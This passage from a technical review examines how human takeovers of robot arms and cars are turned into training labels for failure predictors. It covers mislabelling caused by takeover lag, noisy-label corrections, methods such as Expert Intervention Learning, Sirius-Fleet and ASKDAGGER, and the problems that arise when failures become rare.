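They measure this ambiguity by considering all the policies that keep takeovers to a minimum. If a supervisor steps in whenever the robot departs from the best action, only the best policy qualifies. If the supervisor steps in only to prevent one particular accident, a huge number of policies qualify, including many useless ones. The larger the gap in true task reward between the best and worst of these policies, the less can be learned about the task from the takeovers. With the gear arm, a supervisor who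 only guards against damage might let the gripper hover above the shaft until time runs out, and those steps would enter the training data as normal operation.

### Keeping the policy running during a takeover

Researchers can recover part of the missing outcome by recording which actions the policy would choose while a person has control. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) describes an early version of this method. The person sees a prediction of where the robot is heading and decides whether to take over. During a takeover, the computer keeps sampling the policy's action in each state and stores it with the human's action.

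*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang et al., 2026) brought proactive takeovers to real robot arms with a system called PHIL. The operator wears a headset that shows the gripper's planned path overlaid on the real workspace. The policy plans 30 actions at a time, or 1.5 seconds of motion, and replaces the plan every half second. If the path looks wrong, the operator takes over before the robot follows it. During a takeover, the policy keeps planning from wherever the operator moves the arm, and the headset shows each new plan.

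PHIL logs when a takeover begins and how the person judges each plan during it. For each plan shown while the person keeps control, PHIL stores the rejected motion and the next 1.5 seconds of motion that the arm actually carried out from the same state. When the person lets go, PHIL treats the latest plan as accepted, which marks the point when the person was willing to trust the policy again.

This removes some of the guesswork in the probit model, because the operator can judge the robot's displayed plan instead of imagining what it might do. It could also reveal some needless takeovers. If the policy's next plan already matches the person's correction, the robot may have been about to correct itself.

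The rejected plans contain useful information, at least for improving the policy. The researchers used the same proactive corrections to train some policies to copy the person's motion and others to prefer it to the rejected plan. Learning the preference raised success from 40% to 68% on folding a towel and from 28% to 52% on putting a carrot in a pot and closing the lid. Success rose by only one rollout in 25 on putting a lemon in a drawer and did not rise on picking up a banana. The study did not aim to improve failure prediction, and nobody has yet shown that these pairs of corrections and rejected plans make a better failure predictor.

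The robot never carries out a rejected plan, so the plan's result remains unknown. Later plans also start from states the operator has created. Once the operator has straightened a gear, the policy's next plan shows what the policy would do with a straight gear, but not whether it could have straightened the gear itself.

Previews can also cause false labels. The headset shows 1.5 seconds of motion, but the robot normally executes only the first half second before it plans again. An operator may reject a path because its last part runs into the shaft, even though the next plan would have avoided it. Proactive takeovers come before any visible error, so the recording contains less evidence that the robot was in trouble, and the label depends even more on the operator's judgement.

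## How mistimed takeovers distort the labels

An operator can be right that the robot needs help and still produce misleading labels, because the log records when the person took control but not when the trouble began. The time between the two is the takeover lag. To account for it, Liu and colleagues matched their 15-step pre-takeover window to their operator's average reaction time of about two seconds, and they treated every step in the window as poor.

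These labels are all correct only if the lag is 15 steps. Suppose a gear starts to slip 5 steps before the takeover. The first 10 steps in the window were normal, so their failure labels are wrong. If the gear starts to slip 30 steps before the takeover, all 15 failure labels are correct, but the first 15 faulty steps are labeled as normal. If the operator takes over before anything has gone wrong, all 15 failure labels are wrong.

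A window of W steps and a lag of L steps produce |W − L| wrong labels. Setting W to the average lag doesn't prevent this. If half the lags are 5 steps and half are 25, the average is 15, yet every takeover produces 10 wrong labels. Setting W to the median lag gives the fewest wrong labels in total. For example, lags of 5, 8, 10, 12 and 40 steps also average 15, but their median is 10, because the one very late takeover raises the average much more than the median. A 15-step window mislabels 50 steps in total, while a 10-step window mislabels 39.

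Suppose a robot runs for 400 steps before a human takes over. If the takeover is early, with a lag of 5, two thirds of the failure examples are false. If it is late, with a lag of 30, only 15 of the 385 normal examples are wrong, or about 4%. The 2023 monitor balances its three classes in training, so its classifier would train on the false failure examples repeatedly. But the 15 steps that a late takeover mislabels are the earliest signs of trouble, and a predictor that learns to treat them as normal loses two seconds of possible warning.

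In 2022, Liu and colleagues used the 15-step window to decide which robot actions the policy should not copy. Discarding ten good actions has little effect when the robot produces thousands, but mislabeling the same ten as failures matters much more because failure examples are scarce.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) also used a 15-step window in *Expert Intervention Learning*, but they chose it because their small self-driving car plans 15 steps ahead, not because of reaction time. By the time the car reaches a bad state, it has usually been heading there for about that long. They expect the right window to depend on both the robot and the person.

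### When the error rates are constant

Wrong labels don't always ruin a predictor. In the simplest case, labelling errors occur at the same rates in every situation. Let η be the true risk, the probability that the robot is already failing given what it has sensed and done so far. Let ρ₀ be the false-takeover rate, the chance that a good step is labelled a failure, and ρ₁ the miss rate, the chance that a faulty step is labelled normal.

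A step can get a failure label in two ways. Either it is faulty and the label is right, which has probability (1 − ρ₁)η, or it is good and the label is wrong, which has probability ρ₀(1 − η). Adding the two gives

P(failure label) = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)η.

As long as ρ₀ and ρ₁ add up to less than 1, this probability rises with the true risk. A predictor that learns it accurately will therefore still rank situations correctly, from safest to most dangerous. The scores themselves are wrong, though. With ρ₀ = 0.02 and ρ₁ = 0.3, they look like this:

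| True risk | Probability of a failure label |
|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 1.00 | 0.70 |

An alarm set at 0.5 stays silent until the true risk of failure reaches 0.71, although the person who set it expects a call once the risk reaches 0.5. An alarm set at 0.75 never sounds, even when failure is certain.

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) derives this shift in the threshold and gives two ways to correct it. The first is to weight training errors by label. With these rates, missing a failure label should count 0.64 and missing a normal label 0.36, which has the same effect as lowering the alarm threshold from 0.5 to 0.36. The second is to change the loss so that, averaged over the labelling errors, it equals the loss on the true labels. For a failure label, the corrected loss is 1.44 times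 the usual loss minus 0.44 times the loss for a normal label. On artificial data, the corrected methods were over 88% accurate with 40% of the labels flipped.

Both corrections depend on the label error rates. Natarajan and colleagues suggest tuning these rates by cross-validation when they are unknown. For a robot, a more direct method would be to have someone watch a sample of rollouts, mark where each of the robot's errors began, and count the wrong labels.

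Their guarantees also require each label to flip independently of the others. Takeover labels violate this assumption because one late takeover mislabels a run of consecutive, nearly identical steps. If it mislabels 15 steps, the errors are closer to one mistake repeated 15 times, so they are less likely to average out than independent errors. A log with 15,000 labelled steps from 1,000 takeovers therefore contains much less evidence than 15,000 independent labels would.

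### When the lag depends on the situation

A larger problem is that the rate of labeling errors varies, because people notice some robot mistakes much sooner than others. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) assume that a person adds up the robot's recent mistakes and takes over when the total exceeds their tolerance.

Suppose the tolerance is 2 and the person considers about the last 30 steps. A bad slip that adds 0.5 per step leads to a takeover on the fifth step, while a slow drift that adds 0.1 leads to one on the 21st. A 15-step window is therefore ten steps too long for the slip and six steps too short for the drift. A drift of 0.05 per step never reaches 2 within 30 steps, so there is no takeover and every faulty step is labeled normal.

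The progress rule that Teegavarapu and colleagues fitted to real takeovers has a similar consequence, because a sudden setback crosses its threshold sooner than a gradual one. They fitted one rule to everyone, so the rule doesn't show how much the lag varies between people. Theoretical work often leaves lag out. Pronovost and colleagues assume in their analysis that supervisors respond only to the current state and action, although their experiments also include delayed reactions.

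When the miss rate varies between situations, the predictor can even rank them in the wrong order. Suppose operators spot a dropped gear almost at once, so ρ₁ is 0.1, but are slow to notice a gear that is gradually tilting, so ρ₁ is 0.7. Let ρ₀ be 0.02 in both cases. If the robot appears to have dropped the gear and the true risk is 0.4, the probability of a failure label is 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.4 = 0.37. If the gear appears to be tilting and the true risk is 0.8, the probability is only 0.02 + 0.28 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the more dangerous situation gets the lower score. Changing the threshold can't fix this, and with more data of the same kind, the predictor would only learn the wrong order more reliably.

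Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove that the formula above still holds when ρ₀ and ρ₁ vary with the situation. They also give conditions under which the ranking is unchanged. The error rates must depend only on the true risk, be highest where the outcome is most uncertain, and fall towards both extremes. The amount by which ρ₁ exceeds ρ₀ must not grow as the risk rises.

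These conditions are plausible for someone sorting handwritten digits, who mostly mislabels the ambiguous ones. In one test, Menon and colleagues flipped about 40% of the labels on images of sixes and sevens, mostly on the ambiguous images. A suitable learning algorithm still classified 88% of new images correctly. But a dropped gear and a tilting gear may be equally dangerous even though one is much easier to see than the other, which breaks the first condition.

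More encouragingly, they show that if false labels and misses occur at the same rate in each situation, and that rate is below one half, a threshold of 0.5 separates the situations just as it would with perfect labels. This holds even if the rate varies between situations. But an alarm often needs a lower threshold. To call for help at a true risk of 0.2, the threshold on the learned score would have to be 0.23 where 5% of labels are wrong and 0.38 where 30% are wrong. With a single threshold, the robot would call too often where 30% are wrong or too late where 5% are wrong.

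The lag may also change as the robot improves, though researchers disagree about whether it grows or shrinks. Zhu and colleagues expect people to trust a better policy to recover from small mistakes, and so to step in later. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) cite their earlier finding that people tend to step in sooner when a robot seems more competent. Both could be true for different people or tasks. In either case, a window that suited the first deployment round may be wrong by the third, and the predictor would be learning from labels with a mix of lags.

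One response is to model how label quality changes over time. *Learning from Time Series under Temporal Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Gerych et al., 2024) found that methods that ignore such changes consistently do worse, and it estimates the pattern of errors directly from the data. For takeovers, the useful measure of time is the number of steps left before the person takes over. If lags of 5, 15 and 30 steps are equally common, the last 5 steps before a takeover are certainly faulty, the 10 before those are faulty in two cases out of three, and the 15 before those in one case out of three. A predictor could train on 1, 0.67 and 0.33 as labels instead of using a hard cutoff 15 steps before the takeover.

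Such graded labels require knowing how the lags are distributed, and ideally how the distribution depends on the situation. Wang and colleagues built a model that provides part of this. It uses the motion of a robot arm, including its directness, consistency and distance from the goal, to estimate the probability that a person will have corrected it by each step. The model predicts when people step in but not when the error began, so someone would still have to mark the start of the errors.

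### Turning takeovers into constraints

Spencer and colleagues argued in 2020 that a supervisor gives information by leaving the robot alone as well as by taking over. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, assumes that the person accepts any behaviour that is good enough and takes over as soon as it no longer is. In the fuller 2021 account, the method turns each part of a rollout into a constraint on a score Q(s, a), where a higher score means a worse action.

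- For the robot's steps well before a takeover, Q(s, a) must be at most B, a fixed threshold.
- For the last steps before a takeover, Q(s, a) must be above B.
- For steps under human control, the person's action must have a lower score than every other action available in that state.

Q, which Spencer and colleagues call a value function, only has to put actions on the correct side of the threshold and give the person's actions lower scores than the alternatives. The policy then picks the action with the lowest score. Q doesn't have to satisfy a Bellman equation or predict future reward.

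Training penalises each violation in proportion to its size. Spencer and colleagues set the threshold B to 0, so a score of 0.4 adds a penalty of 0.4 if the step counts as good enough and none if it counts as bad. A score of −0.3 adds a penalty of 0.3 if the step counts as bad. The designer may also count the first steps under human control as bad, since the robot is often already in a bad state when the person takes over. Spencer and colleagues found that they could leave this out when the driver was skilled.

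The constraints use the steps without a takeover, but they don't remove the effect of lag. If takeovers at different lags give both labels to nearly identical steps, the first two penalties on their own are smallest when the score is exactly B, whether 90% of the labels are bad or only 10%. A policy can still choose well, because the third constraint compares actions within the same state. An alarm would have more trouble, because it needs to distinguish a 90% risk from a 10% risk.

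Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp right turn. A person supervised the car and took over to prevent collisions or jerky steering. The car learned to avoid collisions after 1,120 steps, 311 of them under human control. HG-DAgger, which trains only on the steps under human control, needed 560 steps, 223 of them under human control. But its final policy weaved more, with a steering jerkiness of 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for Spencer and colleagues' method and 0.0114 for the person. In this test, learning from the timing of takeovers made the car drive more smoothly but did not help it avoid collisions sooner.

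That supervisor had trained to be consistent and stepped in at about the same level of danger each time. To test the effect of inconsistency, Spencer and colleagues used a simulated racing game in which a neural network decided when to take over. The network often gave very different scores to scenes that looked alike, so some bad states counted as good and vice versa. Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first, then levelled off at a lower level of performance. No person took part in this test, but Spencer and colleagues consider it a good indication of the effect a novice might have.

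### Asking the operator how late the takeover was

Zhu and colleagues build on this work, but drop the assumption that people take over at once. They give the example of a robot that veers off its path and would hit a tree if the operator didn't step in at the last moment. The correction teaches the robot to avoid trees, but not to stay on the path. Their method, Learning from Delayed Intervention, asks the operator to grade each takeover by how far the trouble had gone:

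1. The robot made a minor mistake, such as a slight deviation.
2. It made a serious mistake that would lead to a crash within ten steps, slowed down substantially, or missed a clear opportunity to complete the task.
3. It was in a critical state, and only immediate action could save the run.
4. It had already crashed, or the person took over too late to prevent the run from ending.

The operator can grade the takeovers after all the data has been collected. Four grades are coarse, but Zhu and colleagues argue that people are bad at estimating exact delays and reasonably good at judging in hindsight how late they were. Unlike an ordinary takeover label, grade 4 also records that the run actually failed or that nobody could have saved it.

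The method compares short segments of different rollouts rather than labeling individual steps. Under the tolerance model, a takeover at a tolerance of 3 means that the errors in the segment before it added up to more than 3. If another segment had a tolerance of 2 and no takeover, its errors added up to no more than 2, so the first segment had the larger total. If the tolerances are swapped, the segments can't be ranked. The takeover then shows only that the first segment's total exceeded 2, and the second segment's total might have reached 2.5 without a takeover.

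A network then learns a cost c(s, a) for every step. If Cᵢ and Cⱼ are the total costs of two segments, the probability that segment i is the worse one is

e^Cᵢ / (e^Cᵢ + e^Cⱼ).

With totals of 3 and 1, this probability is 0.88. Training raises the probability for the segment labelled worse. Suppose a 30-step segment before a takeover contains 20 steps of ordinary driving and 10 of drifting towards the kerb. Ordinary driving also appears in many segments without a takeover, so raising its cost would raise both totals and leave the comparison unchanged. The network does better by assigning the cost to the drift. In principle, this lets it find the start of the error without a fixed window.

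The comparisons show which steps are worse than others but not how bad any step is, because adding the same amount to the cost of every step leaves them all unchanged when the segments have equal length. Zhu and colleagues therefore found it essential to add a second kind of training, in which they disturb the expert's actions by random amounts and teach the network to output the size of the disturbance. An undisturbed expert action then has a cost of zero.

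They tested the method in three simulated driving tasks with human supervisors. In Highway, the car had to get as far as possible along a busy four-lane road. The other two tasks were getting through a roundabout and making an unprotected left turn. The table shows the share of runs that ended with the car crashing or leaving the road, which includes driving on the wrong side.

| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
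|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Delayed Intervention | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

In the Highway task, the policy trained with Expert Intervention Learning drove fastest but crashed or left the road every time, after an average of 130 units of distance. The policy trained with lateness grades covered 928 units. Zhu and colleagues explain that when takeovers come late, many dangerous steps fall outside the window and are labeled good, so the learned cost underestimates the danger.

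They also varied the window. Treating all of the last 30 steps before a takeover as bad worked poorly, and so did treating everything outside the window as good. They took this as a sign that the 30 steps included both good and bad ones, and eventually counted only steps more than 30 before a takeover as good. The method still failed on Highway.

The highway result may overstate the effect. In the other two tasks, Expert Intervention Learning had fewer crashes than HG-DAgger, and the lateness grades improved on Expert Intervention Learning by only four to six percentage points. At the intersection, the new method completed no more turns than HG-DAgger. The highway task also had by far the most data, with over 2,200 takeovers.

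Further tests on Highway show how much each ingredient contributed:

| Version of Learning from Delayed Intervention | Crash or road-departure rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.34 |
| Without extra unsupervised runs | 0.50 |
| With noisy lateness grades | 0.58 |
| Without the disturbed expert actions | 0.99 |

The noisy grades used the level of lateness that the researchers had asked the operator to aim for, instead of the operator's own assessment. The rise from 0.34 to 0.58 shows that accurate grades matter, although even the noisy version did better than HG-DAgger. The unsupervised runs were extra attempts in which nobody could intervene, and every crash automatically received grade 4. HG-DAgger cannot use these runs because they contain no human actions, so the fairer comparison with it is 0.50 against 0.85.

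The policy trained on segment comparisons alone learned almost nothing about staying on the road (last row). Training on the disturbed expert actions alone did little better, with a rate of 0.84. The gain came from combining the two. Zhu and colleagues don't report a version in which every takeover got the same grade, which would have been the most direct test of what the grades add.

### From better policies to better alarms

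In a separate experiment, Zhu and colleagues varied only the delay. They trained a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size, with low, average or high takeover delay. As the delay increased, the average reward fell from 4,165 to 3,714 to 3,343, and their measure of early terminations rose from 2.14 to 4.33 to 6.69. The humanoid is too hard for a person to control, so an expert policy made the corrections, and a formula triggered each takeover based on how far the robot's actions differed from the expert's. This makes the delays more precise than a person's would be, but also more regular.

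The humanoid result shows how takeover timing affects the corrections, not the failure labels. HG-DAgger doesn't use data from before the takeover, so a badly chosen pre-takeover window can't affect it. Late takeovers hurt the policy because the corrections began in worse states and didn't show how to avoid those states.

The driving tests are more relevant to labels because two of the methods learn a cost from the steps before a takeover. But these tests also measure how well the resulting policy drives. Zhu and colleagues did not use the learned cost as an alarm or report its miss rate, false alarm rate or warning time, so we can only infer what their results imply for failure predictors.

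The inference is reasonable in one respect, because if a fixed window misleads a policy about which steps were dangerous, it misleads a predictor in the same way. A predictor trained on late takeovers will probably raise its alarm late too, because its training data label the first part of each error as normal.

It is less clear that the remedy would work for a failure alarm. A policy uses the cost to compare actions in the same state, but an alarm needs costs that are comparable between different states, such as a tilting gear and a dropped one, and a threshold above which to warn. A cost function that steers a car well could therefore still make a poor alarm. Grading takeovers also adds to the operator's work, although researchers can instead grade each takeover by the actions that follow it.

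Researchers could test the effect of lag directly by recording simulated rollouts in which they know when each error began, shifting the takeovers by known amounts, and training the same failure predictor on each version. Comparing the missed failures, false alarms and warning times across versions would show how late takeovers can be before the alarms become unreliable, and whether lateness grades recover the lost performance.

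## What happens as failures become rare

Each deployment round is supposed to reduce how much help the robot needs. When that works, it creates four problems for the failure predictor. New takeovers arrive more slowly. A growing share of the old ones show mistakes the robot no longer makes. False alarms start to outnumber correct ones, even if the predictor's error rates stay the same. And if the predictor decides when to call a person, takeovers happen only after an alarm, so the log has no labels for failures the predictor missed.

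### More false alarms for every correct one

Consider a detector that raises an alarm in 95% of failed rollouts and in 5% of successful ones. If a share p of all rollouts fail, its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is

0.95p / (0.95p + 0.05(1 − p)).

A detector that catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of successes has a precision of 95% when half the rollouts fail. When one in 200 fails, 20,000 rollouts contain 100 failures and 19,900 successes. The detector catches 95 of the failures but also raises 995 false alarms, so only 95 of its 1,090 alarms, or about 9%, are correct. Its balanced accuracy is 95% in both cases, because that measure does not depend on how common failures are.

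Some robots' failure rates have already fallen through much of this range. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, policies trained on human demonstrations and corrections initially failed in 19% of test attempts on average across five tasks. Further training on the fleet's own rollouts cut this to 2.67%. On the task with the fewest failures, arranging flowers in a vase, the robots failed once in 120 attempts. The table applies the imaginary detector to these rates.

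| Share of rollouts that fail | Rollouts needed for 100 failures | Detector's precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 95% |
| 19% (fleet average before training on its own rollouts) | 526 | 82% |
| 2.67% (fleet average afterwards) | 3,750 | 34% |
| 0.83% (flower arranging afterwards) | 12,000 | 14% |
| 0.5% | 20,000 | 9% |

The flower figure is very uncertain because it is based on only one failure in 120 attempts. The 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 0.15% to 4.6%, so the detector's precision on this task could be anywhere from 3% to 48%.

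If one rollout in 200 fails, the detector can return to 95% precision while catching 95% of failures only if it raises a false alarm in at most about one in 4,000 successful rollouts.

An alarm with 9% precision can still be useful. Suppose each rollout takes two and a half minutes, about as long as the fleet's phone-packing task, and an operator needs 20 seconds to dismiss a false alarm. Watching all 20,000 rollouts would take 833 hours, while dismissing 995 false alarms would take five and a half. The operator would spend about three and a half minutes on false alarms for each failure caught, which is worthwhile if a failure breaks the gripper but may not be if it only leaves a manual out of a box. This calculation also assumes that the operator checks alarms as carefully after many false ones as at the start.

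Rarity also changes what a fixed threshold means. Developers often balance the classes when they train a failure classifier, so that it sees failures as often as normal operation. If it learns this artificial mix accurately, a score s corresponds to real odds of failure of

s / (1 − s) × p / (1 − p).

When one attempt in 200 fails, a score of 0.95 means the odds of failure are 19 to 199, a risk of about 9%. The score has to reach 0.995 before failure is as likely as success. Unless someone raises the threshold that worked well in the first round, the system will therefore call people for smaller and smaller risks as failures become rarer.

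### Too few new takeovers, too many old ones

If operators step in once for each approaching failure, 100 takeovers at this rate require about 20,000 rollouts. At two and a half minutes each, not counting resets, a fleet of 96 robots could finish them in about nine hours, while a single arm would need five weeks, running day and night. A large fleet collects the takeovers faster, but under human gating people still have to watch 833 hours of robot work to get the 100 labels. Saunders and colleagues faced the same problem when their game-playing programs stopped attempting catastrophic actions.

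Keeping takeovers from earlier rounds provides more failure labels, but most of them may come from older policies. Suppose five rounds of equal length produce 40, 20, 10, 5 and 2 takeovers. Only 2 of the 77 takeovers come from the latest policy, so 97% of the failure labels describe earlier policies.

Some of those labels stay correct, such as a gear on the floor, which is a failure whichever policy dropped it. Others become wrong because the new policy can handle situations that the old one couldn't. Suppose the first policy always jammed when it held a gear off-centre, but the fifth has learned to straighten the gear. A predictor trained on the old takeovers learns to raise an alarm just before the robot corrects itself. These stale labels add false alarms at the stage when false alarms already dominate.

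Using only the latest round avoids stale labels but leaves very little data. With a 15-step window, two takeovers give 30 failure steps. Balancing the classes doesn't add new examples, so the classifier would train on those 30 steps repeatedly and could learn incidental details, such as the lighting that afternoon, instead of signs of failure.

### Failures that the monitor hides from itself

Robot gating adds a bias that more data won't remove. Suppose that in 1,000 rollouts the arm would drop the gear 60 times and tilt it badly enough to fail 40 times. The monitor raises an alarm for 54 of the drops and 12 of the tilts, and the operator takes over each time, so the log has 66 takeovers. The other 6 drops and 28 tilts end in failure without a takeover, so the steps before them are logged as normal operation.

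After that round, 70% of the fatal tilts are labeled normal. A classifier that learns these labels accurately will give a fatal tilt a score of 0.3, even though all of them ended in failure. With a threshold of 0.5, it will raise no alarm for nearly all tilts in the next round, so that round will produce hardly any tilt takeovers. Late takeovers can also make the miss rate differ between kinds of failure, but here the monitor causes the difference and can widen it with each round.

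The log also doesn't show which failures the monitor missed, because every takeover in it followed an alarm. Anyone who used the takeovers as the list of failures would conclude that the monitor had caught them all.

This is the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which cases get a label. A bank has the same problem when it learns who repays loans, because it sees repayments only from people it lent to.

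Full supervision in the first round provides some protection against the selection problem. Liu and colleagues train their 2023 monitor on the data from all rounds, including the labels from when a person was watching everything. Those labels are also the oldest, so discarding them would make the training data less stale but worsen the selection problem.

### Sirius-Fleet and its moving threshold

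*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) describes Sirius-Fleet, a successor to the 2023 monitor. Sirius-Fleet handles many tasks and adjusts as the policy improves, with some parts changing faster than others.

One part of the system, a visual world model, doesn't change once the robots start work. Like the dynamics model in the 2023 monitor, it forecasts embeddings, but it also learns to rebuild the camera images from them. The researchers trained it on recordings of 20 groups of kitchen tasks in simulation and 50 household tasks on a real arm, then froze it. Training needs no failure labels, because it compares the model's reconstructions with the recorded images. Unlike the 2023 embedding, which was trained together with the policy, this model's embedding stays the same, so observations from the first and third rounds remain directly comparable.

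Each task has its own failure classifier on top of the world model, with the same three classes as in 2023. After every round, the researchers fine-tune it on that round's takeovers alone, so it reflects the risks people see in the current policy. Training takes about an hour and a half because the classifier is small and the embedding is fixed.

Each task also has a novelty detector that uses data from all rounds. It clusters past embeddings with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. The detector then measures how far a new embedding lies from its nearest centre. As the robots gain experience, the clusters cover more situations, so fewer count as novel. One drawback is that the clusters also include the bad stretches of the robots' trajectories, so a mistake that a policy makes often enough no longer counts as novel.

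As in 2023, the monitor averages the failure score and the novelty distance over simulated futures, here 20 of them, and calls a person if either average is too high.

The novelty threshold depends on how much help the robot has needed. The monitor ranks the distances of held-out embeddings and places the threshold at percentile θ, so θ = 90 means that the most distant 10% would count as novel. The formula is

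θ = a + b e^(cx), with a = 95.2, b = −17.7 and c = −3.2.

The researchers fitted these three constants to calibration rollouts and then used the same curve for every task, in simulation and on the real arm.

As printed in the paper, x is the human intervention ratio. On the paper's own graph of the curve, the horizontal axis is one minus that ratio, the share of autonomous operation. The two readings give opposite behaviour:

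| Autonomous share | θ if x is the autonomous share | θ if x is the human share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.9 | 93.8 |
| 0.5 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| 0.9 | 94.2 | 82.3 |

The threshold is meant to loosen for tasks that the robot does well, but only the version in the graph does this. As the autonomous share rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the share of held-out embeddings beyond that threshold falls from 14% to 6%. The printed formula is almost certainly a mistake, because it would make that share rise from 6% to 18%, and the best robots would call for help most often.

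Even the correct version of the formula hardly adapts once failures become rare. It gives 94.2 at an autonomous share of 0.9 and 94.5 at 1.0, and it can never exceed 95.2. A robot that needs no help at all would still have about one held-out embedding in 18 beyond the threshold. Novel states tend to come in runs, and averaging over futures smooths out some of them, so there would be fewer calls than this suggests. But the formula gives the novelty detector no way to distinguish a robot that fails once in 20 rollouts from one that fails once in 2,000.

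The formula also treats fewer takeovers as a sign of a better policy. But under robot gating, takeovers also fall when the monitor misses more failures. The threshold would then loosen, and the monitor would trigger even fewer takeovers.

### What Sirius-Fleet achieved, and at what failure rate

The researchers ran three rounds, with full human supervision in the first. In each round, they collected 100 rollouts per task in simulation and 60 per task on the real arm. The success rates, in percent, are averages over 12 simulated and 10 real tasks.

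| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, policy alone | 27.2 | 35.6 | 40.3 |
| Simulation, policy with human help | – | 94.8 | 95.8 |
| Real arm, policy alone | 25.0 | 52.5 | 71.5 |
| Real arm, policy with human help | – | 92.5 | 96.3 |

The human-robot teams performed well given how weak the policies were. In the last round in simulation, the policy would have failed three times out of five without help, but the team failed only about once in 24 rollouts. The paper's scores for return on human effort (ROHE) imply that people still put in about 38% of the effort of full supervision in simulation and 24% on the real arm in the last round.

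These experiments support the design, but they tested it only on policies that fail often. In the last round, the policies alone still failed in 60% of simulated attempts and 28% of real ones. At the real arm's rate, 60 rollouts of a task contain about 17 failures, a workable number for updating a small classifier. If a policy failed only once in 200 attempts, 60 rollouts would contain no failures about three-quarters of the time. The classifier would then usually have nothing new to learn from and would have to rely on what it retained from earlier fine-tuning.

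The researchers also compared Sirius-Fleet with ThriftyDAgger, PATO and MoMaRT on five simulated tasks, and it had the highest combined success and ROHE. They attribute the other methods' lower scores to fixed thresholds, which led to too many interruptions on some tasks and poorer performance on others. This is good evidence for adjusting thresholds between tasks of different difficulty, but weaker evidence for adjusting them as one task becomes easy, which would take many more rounds to test.

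### Setting the threshold by the share of failures caught

*ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanović and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose a target and adjusts the threshold to meet it. The target can be the share of failures to catch (the sensitivity), the share of good actions to allow without asking the teacher, or a minimum combined success rate for the robot and its teacher.

Their robot makes occasional larger decisions, such as which bolt to pick up and which hole to put it in. When its uncertainty is high, it shows the plan to a teacher, who approves or corrects it before the robot moves. This label has no takeover lag, but the method doesn't suit a policy that sends several commands a second.

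To catch, say, 90% of failures, the system has to know how many it is missing, and it has no labels for plans that it never showed to the teacher. Luijkx and colleagues deal with this selective labels problem in five steps:

1. The system takes the most recent decisions, going back far enough to include a minimum number of plans that the teacher rejected. In the simulated robot tests this minimum was 15.
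2. It adjusts the older uncertainty scores for the trend in the policy's confidence, since each update shifts them.
3. It fits a logistic curve that gives the chance of a bad plan at each level of uncertainty.
4. For every plan that nobody checked, it draws an artificial label from the curve. If the curve gives a 4% chance of failure, one draw in 25 comes out as a failure.
5. It finds the threshold that would catch the desired share of real and artificial failures, repeats the draws several times, and uses the median threshold.

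The artificial labels are only as good as the curve, which would be guesswork at low uncertainty if the teacher only ever saw uncertain plans. The robot therefore also shows the teacher a random selection of the plans it is confident about. If the threshold catches a share σ of failures and the robot asks at random with probability r, the total share caught is

σ + r(1 − σ).

With r = 0.2, random questions catch a fifth of the failures the threshold misses, so the threshold needs to catch only 87.5% of failures for the total to reach 90%.

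In a test on images of handwritten digits, the system stayed close to each of nine targets for sensitivity and each of nine targets for the share of good actions let through. It also kept sensitivity near 90% in simulated packing and sorting tasks, and when a real robot arm inserted bolts into a model engine. By the later stages of the engine task, the teacher mostly approved the robot's plans.

The first step would be harder if failures were rare, because it would take more decisions to collect the same number of known failures. If half of all plans are bad and the system catches 90% of the bad ones, it takes about 33 decisions to collect 15 known failures. If one plan in 200 is bad, it takes about 3,300 at the same catch rate. The window is meant to keep out labels from outdated policies, but it would have to span many updates, and the straight-line adjustment for changing confidence would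 have to hold over all of them.

The choice of target also matters more as failures become rare. A robot that succeeds 99.5% of the time meets a minimum success rate of 99% by itself, so the system would ask only its random questions and let most remaining failures happen. With a sensitivity target of 90%, the system would keep looking for those failures, but it would also ask many questions about good plans. ThriftyDAgger has a fixed budget, so it asks for the same amount of help however well the robot does.

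### Audits, outcome checks and old failures

The random questions in *ASKDAGGER* are a form of audit. For a robot that works continuously, an operator could audit the monitor by watching a random sample of the rollouts in which it raised no alarm. If the operator watches 10% of these rollouts and sees three failures, the best estimate is that the monitor missed about 30 in total. If it caught another 95, its sensitivity is about 95 out of 125, or 76%. In retraining, each of the three observed failures can count ten times to account for the ones nobody saw.

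Audits are much better at exposing a bad monitor than at confirming a good one. In the example with 20,000 rollouts, 18,910 are silent and only 5 of those fail, so an auditor would have to watch about 3,800 silent rollouts to expect to find one miss. If the auditor watches 1,000 and finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%, using the standard approximation of 3/n for n clean observations. The silent rollouts could then still include up to 57 failures, and the monitor's sensitivity could be as low as 63%.

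Checking the result of every silent rollout is often easier, since a camera or the next person in the line can usually do it. In the experiments in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, operators reset the scene after every rollout anyway and recorded whether it had succeeded. Such a record reveals the failures that raised no alarm, although it doesn't show when they began. Outcome labels therefore complement takeover labels, which mark the failures that people prevented, by adding those that nobody noticed in time. Checking results misses damage that isn't visible at the end, such as a crack in a gear that is seated.

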